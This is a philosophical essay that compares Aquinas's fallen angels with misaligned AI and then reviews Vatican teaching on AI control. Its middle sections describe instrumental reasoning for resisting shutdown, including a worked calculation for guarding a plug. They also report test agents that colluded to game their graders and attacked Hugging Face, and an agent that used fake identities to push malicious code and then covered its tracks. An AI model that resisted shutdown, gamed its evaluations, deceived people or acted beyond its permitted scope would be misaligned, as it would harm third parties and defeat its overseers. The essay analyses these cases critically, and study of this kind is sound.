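Aquinas thinks that a fallen angel, unlike many people who make bad decisions, never regrets its choice. In question 64 of the *Summa*, he explains this by how angels know things, since he holds that the will holds to its object as firmly as the intellect grasps it. A human being moves from one consideration to another, so someone who has decided to cheat a business partner can later think of the partner's children and give up the plan. An angel takes in everything relevant to its choice in a single act, as firmly as we grasp that a whole is greater than its part. It can go either way before it chooses, but afterwards no further thought will occur to it that could change its mind.

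Aquinas attributes this permanence to the kind of mind an angel has, not to the seriousness of the sin, so the angels who chose well are equally fixed in good. He quotes John of Damascus, an earlier theologian, who said that the fall is to angels what death is to human beings.

This explanation seems to have a problem. If the angel sinned by not considering something, it might consider it later and repent. A Thomist can reply that the angel already knew the rule and chose without using it, so it would learn nothing new from being reminded of it. That reply seems consistent, though it makes the original failure more puzzling.

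In the same question, Aquinas thinks that the demons' natural knowledge is as great as it was before they fell. He also says that the devil still wants what he first wanted, though he no longer believes he can get it. A man who plans a murder and then loses the power to commit it may still wish he could, and if so, his will is as bad as before. Demons can do good things, such as telling the truth, but when they choose to, they do so for a bad purpose, such as deceiving somebody.

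### Why didn't the angel consider the rule?

The carpenter example explains what went wrong with the cut, but it leaves open why he didn't pick up the ruler. The French Thomist Jacques Maritain called Aquinas's treatment of this problem "one of the most original of his philosophical discoveries". Barnwell argues in *The Problem with Aquinas’s Original Discovery* that this treatment fails.

According to Barnwell, Aquinas needs to trace a bad act to a defect that is both voluntary and blameless. A bad act has to come from some defect in the person who does it, and that defect must be in the will, because a defect in the intellect would be ignorance, which excuses people. If the person is to blame for the defect, then causing it was an earlier sin, which needs its own explanation, and so on without end. If the defect isn't voluntary, it's hard to blame the person for the resulting act. Not considering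 the rule is supposed to be a defect that avoids both problems.

Barnwell then asks what "not considering" means, using a distinction drawn by another scholar, W. Matthews Grant. In terms of the carpenter, there are two possibilities:

- **The ruler has slipped his mind.** It is then unclear why we should blame him for not remembering it at the moment he starts to saw. We might say that sawing ought to remind him. But if every action ought to prompt us to think of the rules, then our duty is simply to consider them whenever we act, and what we were blamelessly not thinking about beforehand explains nothing. If only wrong actions ought to prompt us, we would have to recognise them as wrong, and so would already have the rule in mind.
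- **He sees the ruler on the bench and saws without it.** This is clearly his fault. But now "not using the ruler" is just a description of the bad cut, so it can't also be the blameless thing that came before the cut and made it possible.

Aquinas himself replies that the will's freedom to act or not to act is a sufficient explanation. Not considering something is an absence, which Augustine compared to silence or darkness, and an absence doesn't need a cause in the way that an event does. Hoffmann (2020), in *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall*, gives a similar account of the solution, in which an angel doesn't control what it knows, but its will, rather than the knowledge itself, controls how it uses that knowledge. Hoffmann contrasts this with the view of Godfrey of Fontaines, a slightly later philosopher, that the known object causes the angel's choice. Godfrey's view makes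 it hard to see how the angel controlled the choice.

This reply fits Barnwell's second possibility better than the first, since it's hard to imagine an angel forgetting anything. The reply explains how two angels with the same knowledge could choose differently, but it doesn't fully explain why one of them chose badly.

If Aquinas can't explain how a flawless intellect sins, someone might conclude that a flawless intellect can't sin, which is close to what Costa needs. A Thomist is unlikely to accept this, because the fall of the angels is part of Christian belief. De Lubac adds in Aquinas's defence that even if every explanation of how angels sin were inadequate, the claim that any creature can sin would stand, because it rests on the principle that no creature is its own rule. Readers who don't believe in the fall of the angels have only that principle as a reason to accept the claim.

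### Comparisons of AI with angels and demons

Jagannathan's essay came out of an undergraduate seminar in which his students read Aquinas on the angels before turning to the philosophy of AI. He was sceptical about AI, but worried that he might be prejudiced in favour of minds like ours. Angels helped him with this worry because a theory of intelligence that covers beings without bodies doesn't limit intelligence to biological creatures.

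Jagannathan finds one real resemblance between angels and language models. Aquinas says that angels don't truly speak, because speaking requires a body. When Gabriel tells Mary not to be afraid, he produces the sounds of speech to convey his message to her. Jagannathan thinks that a language model's output similarly imitates thinking in words, but that Gabriel, unlike the model, understands his message. In Jagannathan's view, a mind is free from material limits in two ways. Its intellect can grasp the nature of anything, and its will can set its own goals. He thinks that language models have neither freedom and compares what they write to an echo in a cave.

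He concludes that the problem with AI is a poorly regulated industry and not "some hypothesized difficulty of AI 'alignment'", meaning giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. He may well be right about the industry, but his argument about minds doesn't support his dismissal of alignment. At most, it shows that a language model couldn't go wrong in the way an angel did.

Some readers asked Jagannathan why he had left out the demons. In a second essay, extracted on Anglican.Ink as *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, he calls the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "spectacularly absurd". He is more interested in how demons were thought to manipulate people, because he thinks this can show how AI and related technologies put pressure on our intellectual lives. On this comparison, the danger is to our own minds, and a machine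 could pose it without having a will of its own.

Haselager, who works on cognition and AI at Radboud University, compares human beings with animals, angels and machines to learn about human beings. We have to reason to reach the truth, and angels don't. AI, he suggests, can go through the motions of reasoning without ever arriving at understanding. He treats smartness and understanding as separate dimensions and says that AI has made rapid progress on the first and none on the second. (He borrows the word "orthogonality" for this, though Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence and goals.)

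His evidence is fairly old. In 2020, for example, a chatbot told him to look for his fingers on a hand. He expected such blunders to become rarer, but he argues that even rare ones reveal how language models work. Unlike a Thomist, he thinks scientists may one day be able to build a machine that understands.

Haselager's view is close to Aquinas's point about the fall of the angels, though he doesn't discuss the fall. He doubts that wars, poverty and extinctions continue because we aren't clever enough to stop them. He says we mostly know what we should do but don't do it.

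*Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* rejects the comparison between angels and computers altogether. It argues that angels know by intuition, without reasoning, and so differ too much from computers for any analogy to hold. It adds that anyone who wants to know things more as angels do should look instead to the gifts of the Holy Spirit, through which people share in that kind of intuition.

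A language model produces its answer one token at a time, which looks nothing like the intuition of an angel, who sees everything at once. This is a good objection to the view that computers know things as angels do, but Aquinas's explanation of sin doesn't depend on intuition. He says that an angel "or any other rational creature" can sin, because its will has a rule outside itself. His explanation would also apply to a machine that had an intellect but reasoned slowly.

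### Is the fallen angel a precedent for misaligned AI?

People who worry about superintelligence fear a machine that is far more capable than we are, pursues the wrong thing, and can't be stopped or corrected. The fallen angel resembles such a machine because its intelligence survives the fall undamaged and it uses that intelligence for bad ends.

It also goes wrong by pursuing something good. Suppose a medical machine with a real intellect sets out to cure a disease and, to test a vaccine, infects thousands of people without their consent. A cure is good, and the machine might make no scientific mistakes. But it would have chosen without applying the rule about consent, as the carpenter cut without his ruler, so telling it more about the disease would not help.

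The resemblance is weaker on correction. A demon's will is fixed because its mind has no reasoning left to do. A machine might resist correction to protect its present goal, as Dung argued, even if it reasoned step by step and kept learning. Engineers can also change a machine's settings from outside if it doesn't prevent them, which nobody can do to a demon. Still, Aquinas's would-be murderer is relevant to both. Taking away a machine's power to do harm would not show that it no longer aimed to do harm, and a truthful answer could be part of a plan to deceive.

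For a Thomist, the most important difference between an angel and a machine is that only the angel has an intellect and a will. Without them, a machine can't commit the angel's sin or any other. The machine in many stories about AI risk has one narrow goal built into it, which makes it more like Aquinas's fox. Its nature would direct it to a particular good, and pursuing that good could harm others without any fall.

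Angels also make one permanent choice, whereas a language model starts afresh with each run and may answer differently. Angels are not copies of one another either, since Aquinas thinks each is its own species. Catholic Treasury Network's *Sin of the Fallen Angels* summarises his view that the highest rebel drew others after it by its example. But each angel made its own choice, and more stayed faithful than fell. A thousand copies of one AI model would share whatever flaw the original had, so there might be no faithful majority.

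Training makes the comparison more worrying. Aquinas came to think that the devil could not have sinned in the first instant of his existence. He reasoned that whatever a thing does at that instant comes from its maker, as a child born with a defective leg limps from the first step, and that God can't cause sin. The devil had a perfect maker and no bad dispositions, yet he still sinned. An AI system can start out worse, because its trainers' mistakes and the gaps in their data can give it a bad disposition before anyone has used it.

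A Thomist might resist drawing any lesson from this. In question 16 of *De Malo*, Aquinas says that the angels already had everything that belonged to their natural perfection, so the devil's sin must have concerned something above nature, the happiness that only God can give. John of St Thomas, a seventeenth-century commentator, concluded that an angel considered purely in its natural state cannot sin. If so, perhaps a superior intellect with no supernatural calling would be perfectly reliable in natural matters, including whether to let people live. De Lubac replies that Aquinas never imagined a created mind that could be content with its natural good and face no choice about God. Even if John of St Thomas is right, his conclusion probably wouldn't apply to a machine, because angels are safe in natural matters only through having everything they needed from the start, and a machine that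 has to learn could still be missing something.

Angels meet both of Costa's conditions, a superior intellect and freedom from passion, better than any machine could, yet in Aquinas's theology one of them became the devil. A Thomist therefore can't argue that a machine would be good just because its intellect is superior to ours.

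## Can a system that understands nothing escape human control?

Most Thomists will say that a machine can't fall as the devil did, because it has no intellect or will. It might still get out of our control. AI researchers use *loss of control* to mean that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people can't readily regain it. That definition doesn't require the systems to understand anything. Andy Mullins, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame Australia, argues from Thomist premises that machines will never understand anything but might still wipe us out.

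### The Planet of the Snakes

Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military computer network that becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity. In *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, Mullins (2025) asks whether it would need self-awareness to do so. Some writers think it would, including Wang, whom Mullins cites. Wang argues that machines can't threaten us because they lack self-awareness and the emotions that go with it, and so have no inner drive to dominate.

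Mullins answers with a thought experiment, presented as a guide's talk to tourists on a spaceship. On the planet below them, snakes have evolved abilities that on Earth are found in different animals. The snakes live in nests with ranks and jobs. They post lookouts, recognise particular humans, and eat lizards and insects after making them build the snakes' burrows. When they hunt, some drive the prey and others lie in ambush. No humans have lived on the planet for several thousand years. The last ones hid in caves with a single entrance, and one kept a diary describing how people ran from what looked like a chance meeting with snakes and ended up in dead-end canyons full of them.

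The snakes understand nothing in Aquinas's sense. They have only sensitive appetite, as other animals do, and no conscience to hold them back.

Mullins then argues that machines can't be rational. Thomists usually argue this from universals, but he relies on Aquinas's idea of *participation*. A thing participates in a quality if it has the quality from a source and not of itself, as an iron bar in a fire has its heat from the fire. The argument runs roughly as follows:

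1. What a person is doesn't guarantee that the person exists, so existence must come from a source that exists through itself, which is God.
2. Understanding surpasses anything a body can do, and a lesser cause can't produce a greater effect. So matter can't produce an intellect, and people must receive theirs from God too.
3. Being rational is therefore a matter of what someone is, not of what they do. (A sleeping mathematician is rational, and a program that proves theorems isn't.)
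4. So neither evolution nor engineering can make a thing rational by adding one clever ability to another, and there is no threshold at which a machine would wake up.

Readers who don't believe in God will reject the argument's first step. Even those who do might ask why God couldn't give a machine an intellect, if rationality depends on the giver and not on the recipient. But Mullins's warning doesn't depend on this argument, because non-rational machines would be no safer if others could become rational. He uses the argument to discourage people from waiting for a machine to become conscious before they worry. He thinks a machine would need only the appetites and organisation of a predator to dominate a planet, a much lower standard that machines could meet much sooner.

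### Does the comparison hold?

Mullins says that sensitive appetites are "replicable in AI". Sensors would replace the senses, and learning algorithms would replace the pleasure, fear and habit that guide an animal. Such a machine doesn't have to sense anything to be dangerous, though a Thomist may fairly object that its sensors are not real senses. For example, a torpedo can follow the sound of a ship's propellers and sink the ship without hearing anything.

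The lack of evolved drives is a more serious problem. A snake hunts because its ancestors left more offspring if they ate, and nothing similar has given AI systems hunger, fear or a territory. Somebody could copy everything a snake can learn, leave out the hunger, and get a machine that does nothing. Mullins points to faults that researchers have seen in AI systems, such as *proxy gaming*, in which a system pursues a measure of success instead of the success itself. These faults show that a machine may pursue the wrong thing, but not that doing so will bring it into conflict with us, and the agent that ran past the coin harmed no one.

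Mullins's snakes win because he wrote the story that way, but real predators have mostly lost to people. Wolves hunt well in packs, yet people exterminated them in Britain. A Thomist could add that people beat wolves because people understand things, and can therefore invent a trap or organise a hunt for next winter. On this view, a machine with only a predator's abilities would lose for the same reason.

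That objection would be strong if machines had only a predator's abilities. But unlike wolves, machines can copy themselves onto a thousand computers, and they have learned from nearly everything people have written. A disaster doesn't always need cunning, either. The bacterium behind the Black Death, which would rank with the plants on Aquinas's scale, killed a third or more of the people in Europe.

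Mullins shows that a non-rational machine could cause a catastrophe, which is all he claims when he speaks of removing a "metaphysical impediment". To show that this is at all likely, he would need to identify something in such a machine that plays the role of hunger.

### How a harmless goal can lead to resistance

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal won't necessarily be harmless. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website, Self-Aware Systems, he considers a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. It can't win any games after someone unplugs it, so if it picks the actions with the best expected results, it will try to prevent that. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a robot, but they may not be able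 to if it resists.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the robot would win 1,000 games this year if it kept running, and that there is a 10% chance of somebody unplugging it before it starts. It could guard the plug, but this would take up time in which it would have won 5 games. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. If it guards the plug, it can expect 995. More generally, let V be the number of wins if it keeps running, p the probability that somebody unplugs it, and c the wins that it gives up by guarding the plug. Guarding the plug comes out ahead whenever

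V − c > (1 − p)V, which is the same as pV > c.

Here pV is 100 and c is 5. The calculation doesn't include fear of death. According to an essay in Scientific American, a robot sent to fetch coffee would want to go on existing because a dead robot can't fetch coffee, not because the wish was innate or its makers had put it in. The reply to Wang is that a machine can act as if it had a drive to survive or to dominate without having evolved one.

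Omohundro argues in a similar way that such a system would also protect its goal from changes, improve itself, and acquire resources, since more computers would let the robot play more games. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the main idea but thinks the word is misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that few people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so helps with almost anything else they want.

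Bostrom calls the idea *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that they would help. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goal may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one computer, as long as some copy carries on with the task.

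The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who examines the thesis critically, observes that Bostrom is humble about what a superintelligence would want but not about the means it would use. Some caution about the means seems right, because the inequality doesn't always make guarding the plug worthwhile. If the robot has only one game left to play, pV is 0.1 and guarding the plug is a waste of time. If tampering with the plug is likely to fail and to get the robot scrapped, c may be very large. Designers could also give the robot a goal that it achieves equally well when somebody switches it off, though people have found it hard to specify such a goal without side effects.

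Another objection is that the robot has to consider the plug in the first place. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, points out that a program can't look for means outside the search space its designers gave it. An ordinary chess program searches through legal moves, and guarding a plug isn't one of them. This is a good reply for chess programs, but it is weaker for an AI agent that can type any command into a computer, because its search space includes nearly everything people do with computers.

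### Does the argument need understanding?

For the argument to apply to the chess robot, the robot must be able to predict the results of its actions, rank those results, and interfere with the plug. A satnav can do the first two. It predicts how long each route will take and picks the quickest, yet nobody thinks it understands what a journey is for. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in finding means, which requires nothing beyond these abilities, and he allows that a powerful system could be so alien that it has nothing we would clearly call beliefs or desires.

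Bostrom says that agents have instrumental reasons to survive. A Thomist might object that, on Aquinas's view, only a rational being can have a reason for anything. But we can make Bostrom's point without the word "reason". The robot selects the action with the highest expected score, and actions that keep it running tend to score higher. Saying that it "wants to survive" therefore predicts its behavior correctly, even if the phrase is a metaphor.

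The system may not even need to make predictions. Suppose engineers train a program on long tasks and reward it for each one it finishes. Occasionally something interrupts it, such as an expired password, and some of its attempts happen to get round the obstacle. Training will strengthen whatever the program did in those attempts. It could end up with a general tendency to get round whatever stops it, including people, without calculating that this would help, just as a hedgehog rolls into a ball without working out the benefits.

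### The swallows' nests

A Thomist has a better objection than the one about drives. The chess robot has to discover that guarding the plug is a way to win more games, and Aquinas thinks this kind of discovery takes reason.

In question 24 of *De veritate*, Aquinas argues that animals can't relate means to ends, citing as evidence that swallows all build their nests the same way. A swallow that saw its nest as a means of keeping eggs safe might try a different design when mud was scarce. He thinks no swallow does this, because swallows don't judge their own judgement, just as a heavy body doesn't move itself.

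Aquinas uses the swallows again in the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, in the chapter *Against those who suppose Intellect and Sense to be the same*, to argue more broadly that animals other than man have no intellect. Swallows all build their nests the same way, he reasons, whereas beings with intellect work in "diverse and opposite ways".

Applied to machines, the objection is that they can only use means somebody has supplied. Finding a new means requires grasping how it relates to the end, which only reason can do, and machines have no reason. If this is right, the chess robot will never guard its plug unless a programmer thought of it first. A machine couldn't outwit anyone, though it could still be dangerous in the way that a badly aimed arrow is.

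The example of the swallows supports only the claim that whatever has an intellect acts in varied ways, so that uniform behaviour is a sign of its absence. The objection requires the converse, that whatever acts in varied ways has an intellect, and this doesn't follow from the first claim. The objection therefore depends entirely on the idea that nothing can find a new means without grasping it *as* a means.

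Animal behaviour already poses a problem for that idea. De Haan describes how crows and their relatives learn which other birds steal, and hide their food differently when a thief is watching. They also take account of how quickly some foods go off. He thinks Aquinas's remarks on Chrysippus's dog, the hound at the crossroads, are too vague to explain behaviour like this. He still attributes the birds' problem-solving to the estimative power, by which animals perceive things as useful or harmful, and to learning by association, rather than to an intellect. But he admits that nobody has yet explained how non-rational animals solve new problems, and calls this a "genuinely hard problem".

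### What planning agents do to the objection

An AI agent built on a language model usually works in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a plan. A program carries out the first step and gives the result to the model, which revises the plan. Suppose somebody asks such an agent for a copy of an old report, and the library's website is down. The agent might try other libraries, find that a retired engineer has put a scan online, discover that the scan is missing two pages, and write to the engineer to ask for them. Nobody listed these steps in advance. Aquinas could use swallows as an example only because they don't adapt their nest-building in this way.

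A Thomist can reply in several ways.

The first is that the means aren't new. People have always asked one another for missing pages, and the model learned to do so from their writing. As with Aquinas's clocks, the order comes from a human mind. This is often true, but it doesn't protect us. People have also written a lot about how to lie, steal passwords and hide from the police, and a machine that could use all of that without understanding any of it would be harder to control than one limited to a single trick.

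A Thomist could also say that the agent stumbles on its means without seeing them as means, as water runs through a crack in a roof. Aquinas might have resisted this, because in question 22 of *De veritate* he sides with Aristotle against philosophers who said that natural causes produce well-suited results without anything having arranged them for that purpose. He argues that such results would then come about by chance, and so only rarely. But a process that tries many things and keeps what works can produce well-suited results regularly, as natural selection and training do. A modern Thomist can accept this and still hold, as Aquinas did, that God is responsible for the order of the whole.

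De Haan's view that animals pursue only goods tied to their surroundings, or niche, suggests a third reply, that an AI agent is also flexible only within its niche. The problem is that an agent's niche may be everything with an internet connection, which is far larger than a crow's stretch of woodland.

Each of these replies keeps the claim that machines have no intellect by giving up the claim that things without intellect can't find new means. That seems the right choice for a Thomist, but it means that varied and inventive behaviour can no longer count as evidence of intellect. A Thomist who says that a machine understands nothing then has to rely entirely on arguments about immateriality or participation, and no test of what the machine can do will help settle the question. The alternative is to keep the claim about new means and conclude that inventive machines have intellects and therefore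 wills, which few Thomists will want to say.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found means that nobody had given them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks that a program scores automatically, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

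Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They still looked for ways to get a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

The agents divided the work somewhat as Mullins's snakes do. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. A separate summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists shared infrastructure and login details among the things agents hoped to gain. This fits the prediction that systems with many different tasks will all seek resources and information.

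Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn from what happened. A simple drive for self-preservation, like a snake's, doesn't predict this. Bostrom's remark about software that can copy itself comes closer, though each of these agents had its own task. Agents that took such risks sometimes thought they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they would have had less to lose.

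Within hours, the agents could produce the answers their tasks required, but they concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully on the first day without the rest of their effort.

The investigation also has limits. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they say the agents were often unreliable. Some activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

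### The AISI test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident in the same month. It had set seven models a computer-security challenge, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public project using fake identities. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

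The figure of 10 in 122 isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an ordinary AI agent will do this, because AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block misuse and had given the agents open access to the internet. The 19 actions also weren't independent, since most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it broke the rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the full explanation.

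Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. But no agent tried to break out of its isolated environment, and the report describes no attempt to resist a shutdown. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert, although the behaviour had gone on for about three days by then. This was at most a brief and partial loss of control, because people regained control after the agents had acted outside it for a while.

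Neither incident shows whether the agents understood anything. A Thomist can say that their messages and plans were text about deception and cooperation, produced without understanding either. The agents' mistake about the scoring program doesn't show that they lacked understanding, since people with good intellects also waste days on false assumptions. AISI can't say for certain when its agent "understood" that it was acting in the real world, and it seems to use the word to mean only that the agent was treating the situation as real rather than as a test.

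The incidents count heavily against the objection from the swallows. If the agents understood nothing, things that understand nothing can find new means, organise hundreds of other agents and deceive people. If they did understand, most Thomists are wrong to deny that machines can. Either way, nobody can infer from a machine's lack of understanding that it will only do what its makers planned for.

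### Mullins's remedy

Mullins thinks the best protection is to cultivate justice in the people who build and govern AI. Aquinas regards justice as a virtue of the will, and Mullins takes it to mean a settled habit of care and respect for other people. He wants monitoring and legislation to support this habit. He argues that a programmer who doesn't know what makes a human life go well can't build that knowledge into a machine.

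This would help where people build dangerous systems because they don't care who gets hurt. It would help less with goals that nobody intended, since a perfectly just engineer could have trained the agent that ran past the coin. Injustice also doesn't seem to explain the AISI incident, which happened during work meant to protect the public. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Aquinas would call that a failure of prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do. A human maintainer kept the malicious code out by examining it and refusing to approve it, and AISI admits that in several cases the only obstacle was this kind of vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

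## What has the Catholic Church said about AI agency and loss of control?

Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Vatican published three long documents that discuss AI: a note from two of its departments, a study by a theological commission, and an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. All three address control, but mostly in terms of what people do with machines.

The documents differ in authority. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and Catholics ought to accept its teaching on faith and morals even though it isn't normally infallible. A note from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the department responsible for Church teaching, shares in the pope's authority if he approves it, but ranks below an encyclical. The theological commission's documents are only advisory. None of these documents has special authority on technical matters, so a Catholic can believe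 human-level AI is two years away or two hundred without contradicting Church teaching.

### *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025)

Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025, and the two Vatican departments that issued it dated it 28 January, the feast of Aquinas. The note follows him in treating intellect and reason as two ways in which one power works. Intellect grasps a truth inwardly, and reason moves towards one by inquiry.

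The departments think that people who work on AI use "intelligence" in a narrower, functional sense, in which a machine is intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it produces them. The Turing test is based on this sense, since a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human being's. Human intelligence, by contrast, involves the whole person, including the body, the emotions, relationships with others, and openness to what is true and good. The departments conclude that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

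Their main reason is that AI has no body and no personal history. A child learns what "hot" means partly by touching a radiator, while a language model learns from records of other people's experiences. This isn't Aquinas's reason. He thought that angels have no bodies and understand far more than we do, so in his view the lack of a body can't by itself show that something has no intellect. Engineers might also weaken the departments' argument by putting a model into a robot that learns from its own sensors. The departments also say that humans grasp the natures of things and that the soul transcends matter. This is closer to the usual Thomist argument, but they rely on it less when they discuss the limits of AI.

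The departments write that AI can adapt to new situations and find solutions that its programmers didn't foresee, and that this raises fundamental questions about human safety. They don't infer from a machine's inability to think that it will do only what its programmers planned. They have therefore already given up the claim, which Aquinas's example of the swallows seemed to support, that only a being with reason can find new means to an end.

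Paragraph 45 comes closest to describing what AI researchers call loss of control. The departments say that AI systems may follow paths that people can't reconstruct, but "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". They warn that as models become better at learning independently, people may become less able to make sure that the models serve human purposes. This problem comes from how the machine learns, and can arise without anyone being lazy, greedy or malicious.

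These two claims are compatible if a machine pursues its assigned goal by means that nobody wanted, as Mythos 5 did with its fake identities. They don't cover the agent that ran past the coin. If AI systems always pursued the goals we gave them, we could control them mainly by choosing those goals carefully and restricting the means. But that agent's behavior suggests that we also have to check which goal a system has learned.

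#### General AI and superintelligence

The departments define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. They report that some people expect AGI to become a "superintelligence" that surpasses us, while others fear such developments could "eclipse the human person" and still others welcome the prospect. The departments call these possibilities hypothetical and don't estimate how likely they are.

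The departments return to AGI in a section on our relationship with God, where they say that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. They worry about idolatry, since people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning and treat it as something greater than themselves. The departments say that such people would really be worshipping humanity, and would become enslaved to their own work.

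This could happen with a perfectly obedient machine. Suppose a man asks a chatbot every evening whom he should forgive and whether his life has a purpose, and does whatever it suggests. The chatbot has not escaped, and the company that runs it could switch it off at any time. But the man has given up control of his life in a sense that matters a great deal to the Church. No test of whether the chatbot follows instructions would detect this loss of control.

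#### Weapons

The discussion of weapons focuses more on what machines might do. The departments fear that autonomous weapons will make it easier to go to war, put the instruments of war beyond human oversight, and start a destabilising arms race. They object to weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention because such weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. They quote Francis's demand that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

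According to this argument, we should restrict what we let machines do because they lack understanding. Even if a machine can identify a tank more accurately than a soldier can, that accuracy doesn't enable it to judge whether destroying the tank is justified. The argument would apply even to a weapon that always hit the target its commander had in mind, if the commander had left the decision to kill to the machine. It doesn't depend on a prediction that the weapon will malfunction or attack its owners.

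*Antiqua et Nova* says it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. Some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk", because such technology could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity itself. The document says this danger "demands serious attention" and doesn't dismiss it on the grounds that machines can't think.

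In the next paragraph, however, they say that misuse by malicious people is the "more immediate and pressing concern". Their reason is that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and people have misused power before. That is good evidence that some people will misuse AI, but not evidence about how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster that nobody intended. The comparison with tools also fits poorly with the departments' statement elsewhere that AI can come up with solutions its makers did not foresee, which ordinary tools cannot do.

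The ranking was reasonable in January 2025, when there were many more examples of people misusing AI than of AI agents attacking real organisations unasked. The attack on Hugging Face and the incident at the AI Security Institute came a year and a half later. They make it harder to treat the danger of AI agents acting unasked as theoretical, though they don't show that it is greater than the danger of misuse.

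### *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (March 2026)

The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) is mainly about transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology, and posthumanists question whether human beings have anything distinctive to preserve. Only a few of the document's paragraphs deal with AI.

Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* describes the commission as a body that advises the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Its members approved the text unanimously in 2025, and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández authorised its publication in February 2026 after obtaining Leo's approval. That approval allowed the commission to publish the study but didn't make it papal teaching.

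The commission is less satisfied than the two departments with calling technology a tool. It says that tools also change the people who use them. A motorway, for example, lets people work far from home, and they arrange their jobs and families around it. Digital technology goes further because it affects what and how we think.

#### Who controls the algorithms?

In paragraph 36, the commission says that individuals can't always control the algorithms behind AI, and that sometimes even companies and states can't. It adds that nobody has disclosed the algorithms of some systems to any public authority. A law requiring disclosure might solve that problem of secrecy, but it wouldn't help much if a company had published every number in its neural network and still couldn't predict what the network would do next.

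The commission also says in that paragraph that the system manages its "development objectives" independently. It doesn't explain this remark, which seems to contradict the departments' view that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have assigned. Taken literally, the remark is too strong for most current systems, because engineers decide what training rewards. But it could describe a system that has learned an unintended goal, or one that sets its own intermediate goals during a task.

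#### General AI and escaping control

The commission gives its clearest warning in paragraph 38. It says AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control" if people have deliberately weakened or abandoned some aspects of their own intelligence. It reports that some people expect us to then ask AI to manage the problems AI has created, and expect this process to become irreversible.

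A hospital could reach this point without any machine disobeying an order. Suppose it buys a system that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do. It stops teaching junior doctors to diagnose because that seems a waste of time, and the senior ones retire. Ten years later, the system starts to miss a rare disease. Nobody on the staff can spot the mistakes, so the hospital buys a second system to check the first. It could switch both off, but then it would have no way to diagnose its patients.

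In this example, people have given up control and can't readily get it back, so abdicating control and losing it are less distinct than they first appear. Being unable to switch a system off is dangerous whether a badly trained robot goes wrong on its first day or a hospital becomes helpless over ten years. The hospital's dependence on its system would also make it harder to respond if the system began pursuing something nobody had intended.

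The commission notes that some people present this vicious circle as almost inevitable, like a natural process. It seems not to agree, since it describes the outcome as the extreme result of something people would have caused. If people caused it, they could presumably have acted differently, for example by continuing to train junior doctors.

The paragraph is technically weak where the commission says that future quantum processors will make AGI possible. Today's most capable AI systems run on conventional chips, and researchers generally don't think AGI requires quantum computers. Anyone who waits for quantum computers before worrying about AGI might start too late. Three paragraphs later, the commission calls AGI "still far off" but leaves open whether it is a distant dream or an imminent innovation.

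#### Acceleration and self-control

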